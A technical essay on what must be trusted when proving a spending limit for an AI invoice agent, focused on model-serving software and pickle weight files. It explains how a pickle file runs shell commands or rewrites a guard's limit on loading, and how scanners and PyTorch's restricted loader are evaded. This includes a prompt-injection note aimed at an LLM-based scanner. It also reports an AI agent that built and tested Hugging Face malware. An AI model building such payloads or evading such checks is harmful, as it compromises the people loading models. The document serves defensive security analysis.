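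The test for choosing a component's treatment is whether the theorem still holds when an adversary replaces the component. The adversary must have everything the component's process has, including its memory, account, open files and network connections. If it could only return bad values, the test would be nearly worthless, because the havoc proof already covers those.

If the scaffold loads the model into its own process, an adversary in place of the tokenizer, the sampler or the weight reader can set `spent` to 0. All three fail the test, so the company must verify or trust each one. It gains little by verifying the tokenizer alone, because a fault in the sampler could still corrupt the tokenizer's memory.

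The server can run on a separate machine that has no bank credentials and no access to the scaffold's files. The spending limit then holds even if an adversary replaces the entire server, as long as the client library and the reply parser turn every response into either a value or an error. The adversary may send any bytes, send them late or send nothing. The client library and the parser run beside the guard, so an adversary that replaced either one could break the limit. A parser that only has to recognize a whole number can be short enough to verify. The client library handles encryption, HTTP and JSON, so most companies will have to trust it.

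The answer also depends on which theorem is being proved. An adversary that replaces the remote server sees every prompt, so a proof that invoices stay confidential fails unless the server cannot pass data to anyone else.

The company can run part of the test on real software. Fonseca and colleagues linked small test programs to Verdi's interface layer in place of the verified code and simulated duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and false system errors. Their full toolkit, which also tests specifications and verification tools, detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A stand-in model server could similarly test the client library and the reply parser by sending oversized, malformed and delayed replies, though it would cover only the attacks its author had thought of.

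The table below gives default treatments for a company that serves its own model and wants to prove a spending limit. "Isolate" means to run the software outside the scaffold's process and account, preferably on another machine.

| Component | Who controls its input | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and tensor arithmetic, as mathematics | Publisher, and anyone who writes part of a prompt | Abstract |
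| Weight reader | Publisher, or anyone who altered the file | Isolate |
| Configuration reader | Publisher, or anyone who altered the file | Isolate |
| Code shipped with the model | Publisher, or anyone who altered the file | Remove, otherwise isolate |
| Tokenizer | Publisher and supplier | Isolate, and keep it out of the scaffold |
| Template engine | Publisher and supplier | Isolate |
| Image and video decoders | Anyone who can send or supply an attachment | Remove, otherwise isolate |
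| Server front end | Anyone who can reach its network port | Isolate |
| Worker channels | Any process that can connect | Isolate on a private network |
| Cache layer | Everyone whose prompts the server handles | Isolate |
| GPU kernels | Publisher and everyone whose prompts the server handles | Isolate |
| GPU driver | Any program that uses the GPU | Isolate with the server on another machine, otherwise trust |
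| Sampler | The model's scores and the settings in the request | Isolate |
| Tool-call parser | Supplier, through the model's text | Isolate in the server, or verify if it runs in the scaffold |
| Client library | The server, which may be hostile | Trust and say so |
| Reply parser | The server and, through the model's text, the supplier | Verify |

### What published lists leave out

Few published TCB lists give enough information to fill in this table. Sharma and Shah name inference engines and put them outside the TCB. The five lists below mostly omit the software that loads and serves the model.

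| List | Trusted parts | The model | Model-serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Right to History* | A kernel that logs and limits actions | Outside | Not named; outside by default |
| *Agent libOS* | Runtime managers, Python, storage, host system, human operator and others | Output untrusted | Not named |
| Zou and colleagues | Identity registry, local kernel, three adapters, Linux kernel hooks, cryptography | The agent's model outside, two classifiers inside | "Language-model inference" mentioned under limitations |
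| *SoK* | Weights, system prompt, sandboxes, secret storage, retrieval stores | Inside | Not named |
| Jiang and colleagues | Command channel, tool identifiers, interpreter, parser, display, audit log | An arbitrary strategy | Not named |

The list in *SoK* includes the weights but omits the weight reader. For a spending limit, it should do the opposite, because a guard can make the weights harmless but not the weight reader.

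*Agent libOS* includes the packaged files and software dependencies of its optional graphical interface in the TCB when the interface is switched on, because they can reach the parts of the system that the host and operator control. By the same reasoning, an inference library loaded into the runtime's process belongs on the list.

*Right to History* treats everything outside its trusted computing base as untrusted, but this helps only if the threat model covers everything an untrusted component could do. The paper's threat model includes a compromised component that tries to alter the log through the interface of PunkGo, the paper's kernel. It excludes an attacker with root access who edits the database directly. An attacker who ran code in a local inference server might need neither the kernel's interface nor root access. If the server and the kernel ran under the same account, that code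 could change the database file with ordinary permissions.

Zou and colleagues exclude the agent and its language model from the TCB in their main list, but they acknowledge among the limitations that it contains two language-model classifiers. One screens incoming content and the other checks proposed actions. The software that loads and runs these classifiers must therefore be trusted too, and the screening classifier processes hostile text by design.

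Jiang and colleagues define the TCB as fixed components that the guarantees assume correct and that "no model output can alter". Their design handles some failures of the model software. For example, if the model that searches untrusted memory crashes, the interpreter returns the same kind of handle as it does after a successful search. But a flaw in the tool-call parser that let model output run as code could also let that output alter the TCB, contrary to the definition, and they don't specify in their inventory which serving software must be free of such flaws.

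*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) mainly addresses the threat of a hostile cloud operator. It trusts the runtime that deploys the agents and the processor and GPU features that protect a program's memory from the host, but leaves the host's software outside the TCB. It also assumes that a validated component keeps behaving as its attested code prescribes, and does not try to defend against later compromise. An inference server with a parser bug could therefore pass validation and then be compromised by a crafted invoice.

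A list can safely omit the inference server if the server runs on another machine and cannot reach the trusted parts, but readers need to know this. For the invoice agent, a short statement beside the theorem would be enough: the inference server runs on its own machine, holds no bank credentials and may send any bytes; the company has verified the reply parser and trusts the client library, the Python interpreter, the operating system and the network rules that separate the two machines.

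## Pickle weight files: how loading them runs code

The weight reader runs before the agent processes any invoices. For some formats it mostly copies data, but a pickle file is a small program, and reading the file runs the program. Pickle is Python's built-in format for serialization, which means turning objects into bytes that a program can later turn back into objects. PyTorch, the library researchers use to build most models, saves models in this format by default.

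### The pickle machine

Python runs these programs on an interpreter called the pickle machine. Its instructions, called opcodes, work from the top of a stack of objects. Most opcodes build plain objects by pushing a number or a piece of text onto the stack, or by gathering what is already there into a list or dictionary. When the machine reaches the STOP opcode, it returns the top object to the program that loaded the file.

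Slides from a 2024 Black Hat conference talk include a harmless pickle file containing a vocabulary that assigns numbers to two tokens. The table shows the stack as the file loads, with the top on the right. It omits the version number and the opcodes that save objects for reuse. END stands for the vocabulary's end-of-text marker.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
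| EMPTY_DICT | Pushes an empty dictionary | `{}` |
| BINUNICODE | Pushes a text | `{}`, `'sym2idx'` |
| GLOBAL | Imports the class `OrderedDict` from the module `collections` | `{}`, `'sym2idx'`, the class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Pushes an empty tuple of arguments | `{}`, `'sym2idx'`, the class, `()` |
| REDUCE | Pops the arguments and the class, calls the class, pushes the result | `{}`, `'sym2idx'`, an empty OrderedDict |
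| MARK and four pushes | Notes a position, then pushes two tokens and their numbers | the same, then a mark, `END`, `0`, `'the'`, `1` |
| SETITEMS | Moves everything above the mark into the OrderedDict | `{}`, `'sym2idx'`, `{END: 0, 'the': 1}` |
| SETITEM | Stores the top object in the first dictionary under `'sym2idx'` | `{'sym2idx': {END: 0, 'the': 1}}` |
| STOP | Returns the top object | |

Even this file imports a class by name and calls it, because the pickle machine has no opcode for creating an OrderedDict directly.

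### One changed call

GLOBAL imports whatever name the file contains, and REDUCE calls whatever lies below the arguments on the stack. An attacker therefore only needs to change this one call. They replace the name with that of Python's function for running a shell command, and put the text of the command in the tuple, which was empty in the original. When the machine reaches REDUCE, the operating system runs the command.

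In this crude version, loading then fails because the function returns a status number, and SETITEMS can't store tokens in a number. But the function has already run, because the machine executes each opcode as it reads it, without first checking the whole file. The security company ReversingLabs tested this with a pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk. Its researchers added one stray opcode just before STOP, and loading ended in an error, but only after the text had been written. An attacker can avoid the error by putting the call before the model's real contents and having the machine discard the result, so the user still gets a working model.

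A pickle file can run ordinary Python code even though the pickle machine has no loops or conditional jumps. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) explains that GLOBAL and REDUCE run this code outside the machine and put the result back on its stack. GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE, because importing a Python module runs the statements at its top level. Hugging Face's guide *Pickle Scanning* makes the same point. An attacker who relies on imports alone needs a suitable module on the victim's machine, either installed by the victim or included with the model.

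*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) sorts the sensitive opcodes into imports, invocations and alterations. Among the imports, GLOBAL reads a name from the file, while STACK_GLOBAL takes it from the stack, where earlier opcodes have put it. A third kind of import uses a number that Python looks up in a registry of extensions. The invocations include REDUCE and several opcodes that construct objects. BUILD restores an object's saved attributes, calling the class's own method for this if it has one.

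The alterations, such as SETITEM and APPEND, can change objects that don't belong to the model. In an attack that Qin and colleagues constructed, the file imports the extension registry and edits it so that a number later in the file resolves to the shell function. The invoice agent would be open to a simpler attack if the scaffold loads the model in its own process. GLOBAL can fetch the dictionary that holds a module's names, so a file whose author knew the name of the guard's module could use SETITEM to change `LIMIT` from 10,000 to ten million without calling any function.

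### Why pickle allows this

The pickle module runs code on loading by design, because it can't know in advance how to rebuild objects of the classes that programmers define. A class may therefore define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and its arguments. On saving, Python writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, and on loading, the pickle machine calls the function. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor (a block of numbers) that saves only the name of another file. When a program loads the tensor, the machine calls a library function that reads the weights from that other file. The machine handles this function and the shell function the same way, since Python can import both by name.

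Python's documentation warns that the *pickle* module "is not secure" and advises readers to unpickle only data they trust. PEP 307, a design document for the format, notes that nobody had ever done the extensive code audit needed to prove that unpickling untrusted data cannot invoke unwanted code.

PyTorch adopted pickle anyway. Pickle is convenient for machine learning because most of the field's code is in Python, and pickle can save almost any Python object, including a model whose author has just changed its structure. Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar* notes that pickle is also part of Python's standard library, so users don't have to install it. Kellas and colleagues also attribute its spread to ease of use.

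*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a PyTorch model file as essentially a ZIP archive that typically contains a pickle named `data.pkl`. Most of the model's numbers are stored elsewhere in the archive as raw bytes, and the pickle holds the calls that assemble them into tensors. An ordinary model therefore uses the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes throughout, and a loader that rejected them would reject nearly every PyTorch model.

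The advice to unpickle only trusted data suits a laboratory that reloads its own experiments. But as ReversingLabs observes, it conflicts with the idea of an open platform, where people download models from strangers.

### Before the first prompt

The invoice proof starts at the loop and has no line for loading. A contract for the missing step might look like this:

```
procedure load_model(file) returns (m)
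    requires harmless(file)     // needed for pickle
    modifies nothing
```

For a pickle file, the last clause is true only if the first is. The first is hard to establish because whether a file is harmless depends on what each function it imports does with its arguments, and those functions can come from any library on the machine. Scanners try to establish this condition before loading, and restricted loaders try to enforce it during loading by refusing every function that isn't on an approved list.

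If the condition fails, code in the file runs with the process's own permissions, the strongest of the callee powers described earlier, before the guard has checked any payments. The file doesn't need to contain a usable model for this to happen.

Setting `spent` and `LIMIT` again after loading doesn't make the proof valid again, because the pickle's code may have started a thread that acts later or replaced the function that approves payments. Kellas and colleagues also include a delayed attack in their threat model. The pickle file overwrites a method of the model object, and the attacker's code runs only when the program later uses the model, so checking the guard immediately after loading would find nothing wrong.

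An isolated inference server still protects the spending limit, but only if the company loads the file nowhere else. If a developer first loads it on a laptop to test the model, the code in the file runs there, with the developer's passwords and access to the company's source code.

### How common pickle files are

Three measurements of Hugging Face give very different answers, in part because they count different things.

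| Source | Models counted | How the researchers recognized pickle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 repositories of any popularity, July 2024 | File extension | About 55% of the model formats found |
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 | File extension | 44.9% of repositories contain pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, created from July 2025 to June 2026 | File extension, then a scan result or a check of the file | 9.3% of repositories contain pickle |

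(A repository is a model's page and its files. Zhao and colleagues counted a repository once for each format in it.)

Kellas and colleagues found that pickle made up 44.9% of popular models, and Qin and colleagues put it at 9.3% little more than a year later, but the two studies counted different sets of models, so the figures don't measure a decline. Kellas and colleagues counted every popular repository, including those uploaded years earlier and never converted. Qin and colleagues left out everything created before July 2025. Their figure suggests that people who publish new models mostly choose other formats, but it doesn't show how many of the older pickle files are still in use.

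The methods differ too, though this probably explains much less of the gap. Several kinds of file can have names ending in `.bin`, so the extension alone doesn't show that a file is pickle. Qin and colleagues found 10,125 files with suspicious extensions. They accepted 8,859 as pickle because Hugging Face's scanner had returned a pickle result for them. They checked the other 1,266 by loading them in an isolated container or inspecting their contents, and found that 685 were pickle, 580 were not, and one was inaccessible. The total was 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories. Relying on extensions alone would have raised the file count by only about 6%. Measuring a trend would require the same age limit and the same test at both dates.

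Download figures are also imperfect evidence of how often people load pickle files. In the March 2025 data, repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Those that offered both pickle and SafeTensors, a format that holds only numbers and labels, had another 1.7 billion, but many of those users will have loaded the SafeTensors file instead. The 400 million is better evidence because those users had no alternative in the same repository, though a download doesn't show that anyone opened the file. Kellas and colleagues also found that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose over the two years they studied.

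A company choosing a new model for its invoice agent can probably avoid pickle, but one that depends on an older or more specialized model may have to use it. Well-known publishers also distribute pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found more than 500 pickle-only models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, and the newer sample includes pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular pickle file in that sample, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

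### Malicious models on public hubs

Zhao and colleagues built a tool called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Of the 760,999 models listed, they scanned the 705,991 that had no access restrictions. MalHug identified 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800 of those scanned. Seventy-six used pickle or a closely related format. The other 15 used Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras library that stores Python code in the model file.

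The count of 91 includes demonstrations. When the researchers read the code by hand, some of it turned out to be experiments by other researchers that posed no direct harm. The remainder included code for remote control and for stealing information. (Two of the paper's most vivid cases, a program that stole Chrome passwords and a script that reported running processes to an outside server, came in repositories' dataset-loading scripts and not in weight files.)

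Demonstrations are sometimes hard to tell from attacks. One account published ten models with the label "for research use" and a warning not to download them. Loading one opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to a remote machine and runs the commands it receives. The connections led to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Whatever the author intended, the warning would not stop a server that downloads and loads models automatically.

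The two models that ReversingLabs reported in February 2025 as nullifAI are also ambiguous. The first part of each pickle opened a reverse shell to a fixed address, and the rest was broken. Their author compressed them as 7z archives, which PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept for a new technique, and CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* repeated that assessment. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report.

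The files in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* look much more like preparation for real attacks. Two of them were only 495 bytes, far too small for a useful model. Loading one with PyTorch ran a shell command that downloaded and executed a script. The script detected the computer's processor type, then fetched and started a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. The attacker built the trojan with VShell, a tool made for authorized security tests but now also used by criminals, and hid its control server behind a Cloudflare tunnel. Rapid7 traced the files, the commands and the server, but identified no victim.

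In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a malware campaign that an AI agent had built and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the first model, a fake version of Meta's Llama with two malicious pickle files. The payload, which was also in Python files that came with the model, collected environment variables and the access token that a program uses inside a Kubernetes server cluster. It uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after publication, the agent ran the payload on its own machine and exposed its API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no outside victim. But if a company had kept its bank key in an environment variable, this code would have stolen the key when the model was loaded.

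Attackers can reach model users without pickle. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described a malicious copy of an OpenAI release that had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The malware was in an ordinary Python script that users had to run themselves. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan at the end of GGUF files, which, unlike pickle files, don't run code when loaded. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and someone still had to unpack and start the trojan.

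A proof can't use the low rate of malicious files as a premise, because it has to hold for the specific file the company loads. The publisher's name isn't a reliable guide to whether that file is safe. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who use leaked access tokens to upload files from a reputable account, and others who register names that a well-known organization has abandoned. A model can thus become malicious while its address stays the same. Recording a cryptographic hash of the file and loading only a copy that matches it prevents a later substitution, but doesn't help if the first copy was already malicious.

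## Scanners and restricted loaders for pickle files

Suppose the model the company wants for its invoice agent exists only as a pickle file. The company can scan the file before loading it, load it with a restricted loader, or do both. A scan's result applies only to the file scanned and may be wrong. A proof needs a claim about every file, which a restricted loader can support, but the company then has to trust the other software that the claim depends on.

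### Denylists, allowlists and tracing

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and compare the names of the functions and classes it would import with a list. ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist, so it flags only names listed as dangerous. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags any name that isn't on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the files it hosts, uses both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge names that are on neither.

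*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains the inherent weaknesses of denylists and allowlists. Python has only a few functions that run arbitrary code, but many library functions pass their arguments to one of them, so a denylist is never complete. An allowlist would have to include whatever each AI library needs to rebuild its models, and the libraries keep adding functions.

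A function's name also tells a scanner little about how a file uses the function. Python's `getattr` fetches part of an object by name, and an attacker can use it to reach the shell function. Ultralytics' image-recognition models use it to fetch a method of their own detection module. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 recent files that Hugging Face's scanner had labelled unsafe and found no malicious behaviour. Most were fine-tuned Ultralytics models.

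ModelTracer, a tracing scanner, loads the file and records the resulting requests to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. This runs the attacker's code, so it requires a sandbox, and the code may behave differently there. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got some payloads past ModelTracer by having them check for a virtual machine before acting.

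DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, traces the pickle machine without executing the dangerous steps. The AI library's own loader finds the pickle inside the model file, and DITTO then takes over. It executes routine opcodes but substitutes a placeholder for each sensitive import, call or alteration, recording where the value would have come from. It then discards every step unrelated to a sensitive one, which shortens the average trace from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000. A language model uses the remaining trace to classify the file as malicious or not.

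### What the scanners caught

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 252 benign models, made with 16 libraries, and 84 malicious ones. They took 82 of the malicious files from earlier studies of Hugging Face and built the other two to evade scanners. ModelScan missed nine malicious files and raised 16 false alarms. Five of the nine used functions missing from its denylist, three loaded a second payload at run time, and one had its payload after a STOP opcode, where ModelScan stops reading. The pickle machine also stops there, so another program would have to run that payload. ModelTracer raised no false alarms but missed 40 malicious files, because it looks for only four system calls and doesn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

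Qin and colleagues used a larger collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious files, which they call PickleBench. Most of the malicious files come from the set that Kellas and colleagues assembled. (Pradhan and colleagues gave the name PickleBench to a different collection, which they generated themselves, so scores on the two aren't comparable.)

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms | Misses | Seconds per file |
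|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The false-alarm and miss rates leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, so PickleScan's 0% miss rate excludes seven malicious, unusually packaged files that it failed to open. Those seven would get through at a company that treats a scanner crash as a pass instead of rejecting every file its scanner can't read.

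DITTO's 0% miss rate depends on which language model classifies the files. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it missed nothing in three runs. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 files, mostly obvious demonstrations such as a command that prints a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it had no misses or false alarms. The default model raised 20 false alarms over the three runs, and in seven of them it contradicted itself by describing harmless behaviour and then calling the file malicious. An attacker can also put instructions to the language model in the file, because the model's input includes text from it. Qin and colleagues tried this once, with a note telling the model to ignore all warnings. DITTO still detected the attack, but one attempt is little evidence about what a persistent attacker could achieve.

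### Ways around a scanner

Liu and colleagues used a tool called PickleCloak to search systematically for ways to evade four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, and the online services of Hugging Face and Protect AI.

The researchers first identified 22 routes, across five libraries, by which a program can end up loading a pickle. Many involve nested archives or compression. For example, Joblib can compress a pickle file when saving it, and PyTorch still opens an old tar-based format that it no longer writes. The researchers tested the routes with the most conspicuous payload available, a direct call to the shell function. Nineteen of the 22 still evaded all four scanners, which never found the pickle inside the file.

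They also found nine ways to make a scanner fail with an error while the model still loads. Seven of these worked against all four scanners. Finally, they searched Python's built-in libraries and three common packages for functions that an attacker could use in place of the well-known dangerous ones. They found 133, and the best scanner missed 89% of them.

Vendors have since fixed some, but not all, of these gaps. When Pradhan and colleagues tested newer versions on 57 files from this work, PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none. PyTorch's restricted loader rejected all 57 because it can block a dangerous function without identifying it as dangerous.

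### From a detection rate to a bound

A check is sound if it never accepts a harmful file:

```
for all files f:   accepts(f) implies harmless(f)
```

The contract for loading a pickle file requires that every file that passes the scanner is harmless, or at least that this holds for the file the company loads. A single harmful file that passes disproves the general claim, and Liu and colleagues produced many such files for the scanners they tested.

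DITTO has no known counterexample in its default configuration, so consider the most that its score could establish. Let p be the share of malicious files that it misses. If the 92 files are independent random draws from all malicious files, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^92. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^92 = 0.05
         p = 1 − 0.05^(1/92) ≈ 0.032
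```

DITTO's result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3.2%. Repeating the test three times on the same files doesn't lower that bound. To lower it to one in a million, DITTO would have to scan about three million malicious files without a miss, far more than anyone has found.

Even a 3.2% miss rate would be too high against an attacker who can try again. At that rate, someone who drew 92 fresh files from the same population would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker doesn't draw at random. The code of all four scanners in the table is public, so the attacker can run them privately and change a file until it passes before uploading it. The bound doesn't apply to a file selected or modified to evade the scanner.

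### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch has had a restricted loader, called weights-only mode, since version 1.13. Without this mode, `torch.load` passes the file to Python's pickle module. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, explains that weights-only mode uses a rewritten unpickler that imports no modules and calls only an approved list of functions and classes needed to rebuild plain tensors. The post also mentions an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's training runs, partly by putting code into saved models.

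The mode became the default in PyTorch 2.6, released on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, but it had only reached the nightly test builds by then. Developers using older versions have to turn the mode on.

The mode also rejects some legitimate models. It refuses any model saved as a complete Python object, and it refuses NumPy arrays unless the user approves the classes they need. Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and could analyse 1,426 of them. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model used something outside the allowlist. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

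In their test with 252 benign models, the mode loaded only 157, or 62.3%. The figure is lower because of the choice of models. All 95 rejections came from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO), and the mode loaded every model from the other twelve. The company can therefore quickly check whether the mode rejects the file by trying to load it in an isolated process with the mode on.

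### PickleBall's policies

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall for models that a single fixed list excludes. It generates a separate list for each library from the library's source code. This works because a model file normally contains an object of a class that the library defines, and the class definition shows most of what is needed to rebuild that object.

PickleBall starts with the model's class. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to a list of the file's allowed imports and to a shorter list of allowed calls, then examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, it adds the class to the import list and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this until it finds no new classes, which took 9 to 30 seconds for the libraries in the study.

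When a file references something that isn't on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a stub, an empty object that raises an error when used. This lets a model load even if its file contains unneeded records left over from training. It also blocks a delayed attack in which a file replaces one of the model's methods with something not on the list, because the program calls the stub instead and gets an error.

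| Loader | Benign models loaded, of 252 | Malicious models stopped, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only mode | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |

PickleBall's gain over weights-only mode comes entirely from the four difficult libraries, where PickleBall loaded 46 models and weights-only mode loaded none. On the other libraries, PickleBall did slightly worse because it blocked an additional pickle file that two speech models load during use. YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute most of these to inconsistent names, where a file refers to `models.common.Conv` but the policy lists the same class under a longer name.

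Qin and colleagues inspected one of the 84 files labelled malicious, ran it in a sandbox and reclassified it as benign. If they are right, both loaders blocked all 83 malicious files and wrongly blocked one more benign model.

PickleBall added 2.6% on average to the time spent in the pickle loader, compared with the Python version of that loader. Programs normally use the faster C version, so the slowdown in practice could be larger. For five of the 16 libraries, the researchers also had to edit between about 10 and 100 lines of source code by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

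If a restricted loader stopped all 84 files, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3.5%, by the calculation above. The loader's mechanism is the better reason to trust it, because the mechanism also applies to files that no researcher has collected.

### What the proof then has to trust

With a restricted loader, the company can drop the condition that the file is harmless:

```
procedure load_restricted(file) returns (m)
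    requires true        // any file will do
    modifies nothing
```

If the loader refuses the file, the agent doesn't start, which can't break the spending limit. But nobody has proved the second clause, and it depends on four assumptions:

- The allowed functions do no harm, whatever arguments the file gives them and in whatever order it calls them.
- The loader applies its list to every file and has no memory-safety errors of its own.
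- Each name on the list still refers to the genuine function in the Python environment.
- Nobody has turned the restriction off or added to the list.

An attacker could try to chain together allowed functions that are harmless individually to do something harmful, as attackers have long done with existing code in ordinary programs. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall but don't rule one out. For most libraries in their study, the policy let a file call 61 functions, although the models they examined typically called two. A reviewer would have to check each of the 61. The import lists are longer, with between 767 and 1,816 entries.

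The loader itself has failed at least twice. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a way to run commands through `torch.load` even with weights-only mode on. The flaw affects PyTorch up to version 2.5.1 and is rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The person who reported it points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's security page had called this setting safe, so careful users were relying on it. The flaw seems to have arisen because PyTorch passed files in TorchScript, another of its formats, to a separate loader that the setting didn't restrict. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, and the database published its entry 11 weeks later.

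The other flaw was that the restricted pickle machine lacked two checks, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026). A file could apply the opcodes that store dictionary entries to objects that weren't dictionaries, and it could declare a number of elements that didn't match the data in the archive. Either could corrupt memory and potentially let the attacker run code without calling a forbidden function. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the same flaw, lists every version before 2.10.0 as affected. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.10 on January 21, 2026, so the default loader had this flaw for almost a year. PyTorch had by then become more cautious about the mode. In October 2025 a developer added the mode's limitations to the project's security policy, according to the revision history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

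The fourth assumption often fails even without an attacker. The flair library turns weights-only mode off in its loading function because its models need classes outside the list. NVIDIA's NeMo also turns the mode off. A company with the latest PyTorch may therefore have no protection, and it has to check the call to `torch.load` inside whichever library it uses. Users can also weaken the list themselves. When the mode refuses a file, the error message shows how to approve the missing class, and a user who keeps approving classes until the file loads is letting the file's author decide which classes are allowed.

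### What ShadowPickle needs on the victim's machine

Pradhan and colleagues describe ShadowPickle as the first attack to get past weights-only mode. Each of its three variants works only if the victim does something besides load the file.

| Variant | What the victim installs or downloads | Weights-only mode | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | A public Python package that can run commands | Must be off | 42% |
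| External module | A Python file that comes with the model | Must be off | 41% |
| Overwritten module | The attacker's package, which replaces part of Python's standard library | Can stay on | 63% |

The third variant replaces `OrderedDict`, the dictionary class that ordinary PyTorch models use and that weights-only mode allows. The attacker's version behaves normally unless it receives a string, which it runs as code. The model file references `collections.OrderedDict`, as many harmless files do, and passes it the payload. The loader makes the call because the name is on its list of allowed names.

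The restriction on the pickle machine works as designed here, but the environment is compromised because the victim has already installed the attacker's package. That package could do harm as soon as any program used the altered class, even without a model file. The pickle file helps the attacker conceal the attack because it imports nothing suspicious and can arrive long after the package.

An attacker could plausibly get someone to install the package. Some models come with a `requirements.txt` file, which lists packages to install, and users tend to follow it. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 such files among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. The company can prevent this by installing only packages it has chosen and checked itself.

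The 63% is an average over five open-source tools that performed very differently on 1,000 files. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none, weights-only mode rejected 39, ModelTracer caught 821, and Fickling caught all of them. Fickling's score means little, because it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 benign models. Weights-only mode rejected the 39 files only because of where the payload sat in them, and it accepted every file once the researchers had moved the payload.

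They also uploaded samples to four model hubs, but only Hugging Face scanned them. OpenCSG has a scanner but didn't run it on the samples, and ModelScope and GitHub have none for models. On Hugging Face, the overwritten-module sample passed all five scanners, while the site's version of PickleScan marked the other two variants as suspicious. The abstract's claim of evading ten scanners and four hubs is accurate for the hubs mainly because three of them didn't scan the samples.

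As a remedy, Pradhan and colleagues changed weights-only mode to check whether standard modules come from the third-party package folder. The modified loader rejected all 1,000 files. The check would probably not stop an attacker who knew about it, because a package that can replace `collections` can also replace the code that does the check.

### Scanning as triage

Scanners are still useful to the people who run model hubs. Hugging Face can't control how its users load files, and many of them use libraries that switch the restriction off. According to Liu and colleagues, companies such as Hugging Face and Protect AI regard scanning by the hub as the best compromise between security and convenience. Liu and colleagues recommend that hubs keep updating their scanners with newly found functions and loading routes. When they reported an unsafe loading route in NeMo, NVIDIA acknowledged the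 problem but deferred a fix for a year, saying that a fix would make the application unusable. People who use such software probably have no protection other than a scanner.

Scanners also catch most of the malware that attackers have published. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 malicious files from Zhao and colleagues' collection. Those files were already public, so the tools' developers may have tuned their lists to catch them. Even so, a scanner that stops careless attackers forces the others to do more work to evade it.

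The main drawback of scanning is false alarms. If about one file in 7,800 is malicious, as the count by Zhao and colleagues roughly suggests, 10,000 files would contain one or two attacks. At the rates in the table above, PickleScan would raise almost 2,900 false alarms on them and DITTO about 70. A security team can look through 70 reports, especially since DITTO shows the steps that led to each verdict. DITTO would take about 12 hours to scan the files, compared with 35 minutes for PickleScan. Users who have to judge the warnings themselves are worse off. Hugging Face's scanner had put the label "caution" on about a third of the recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues counted, and Liu and colleagues expect people who see so many harmless warnings to stop reading them.

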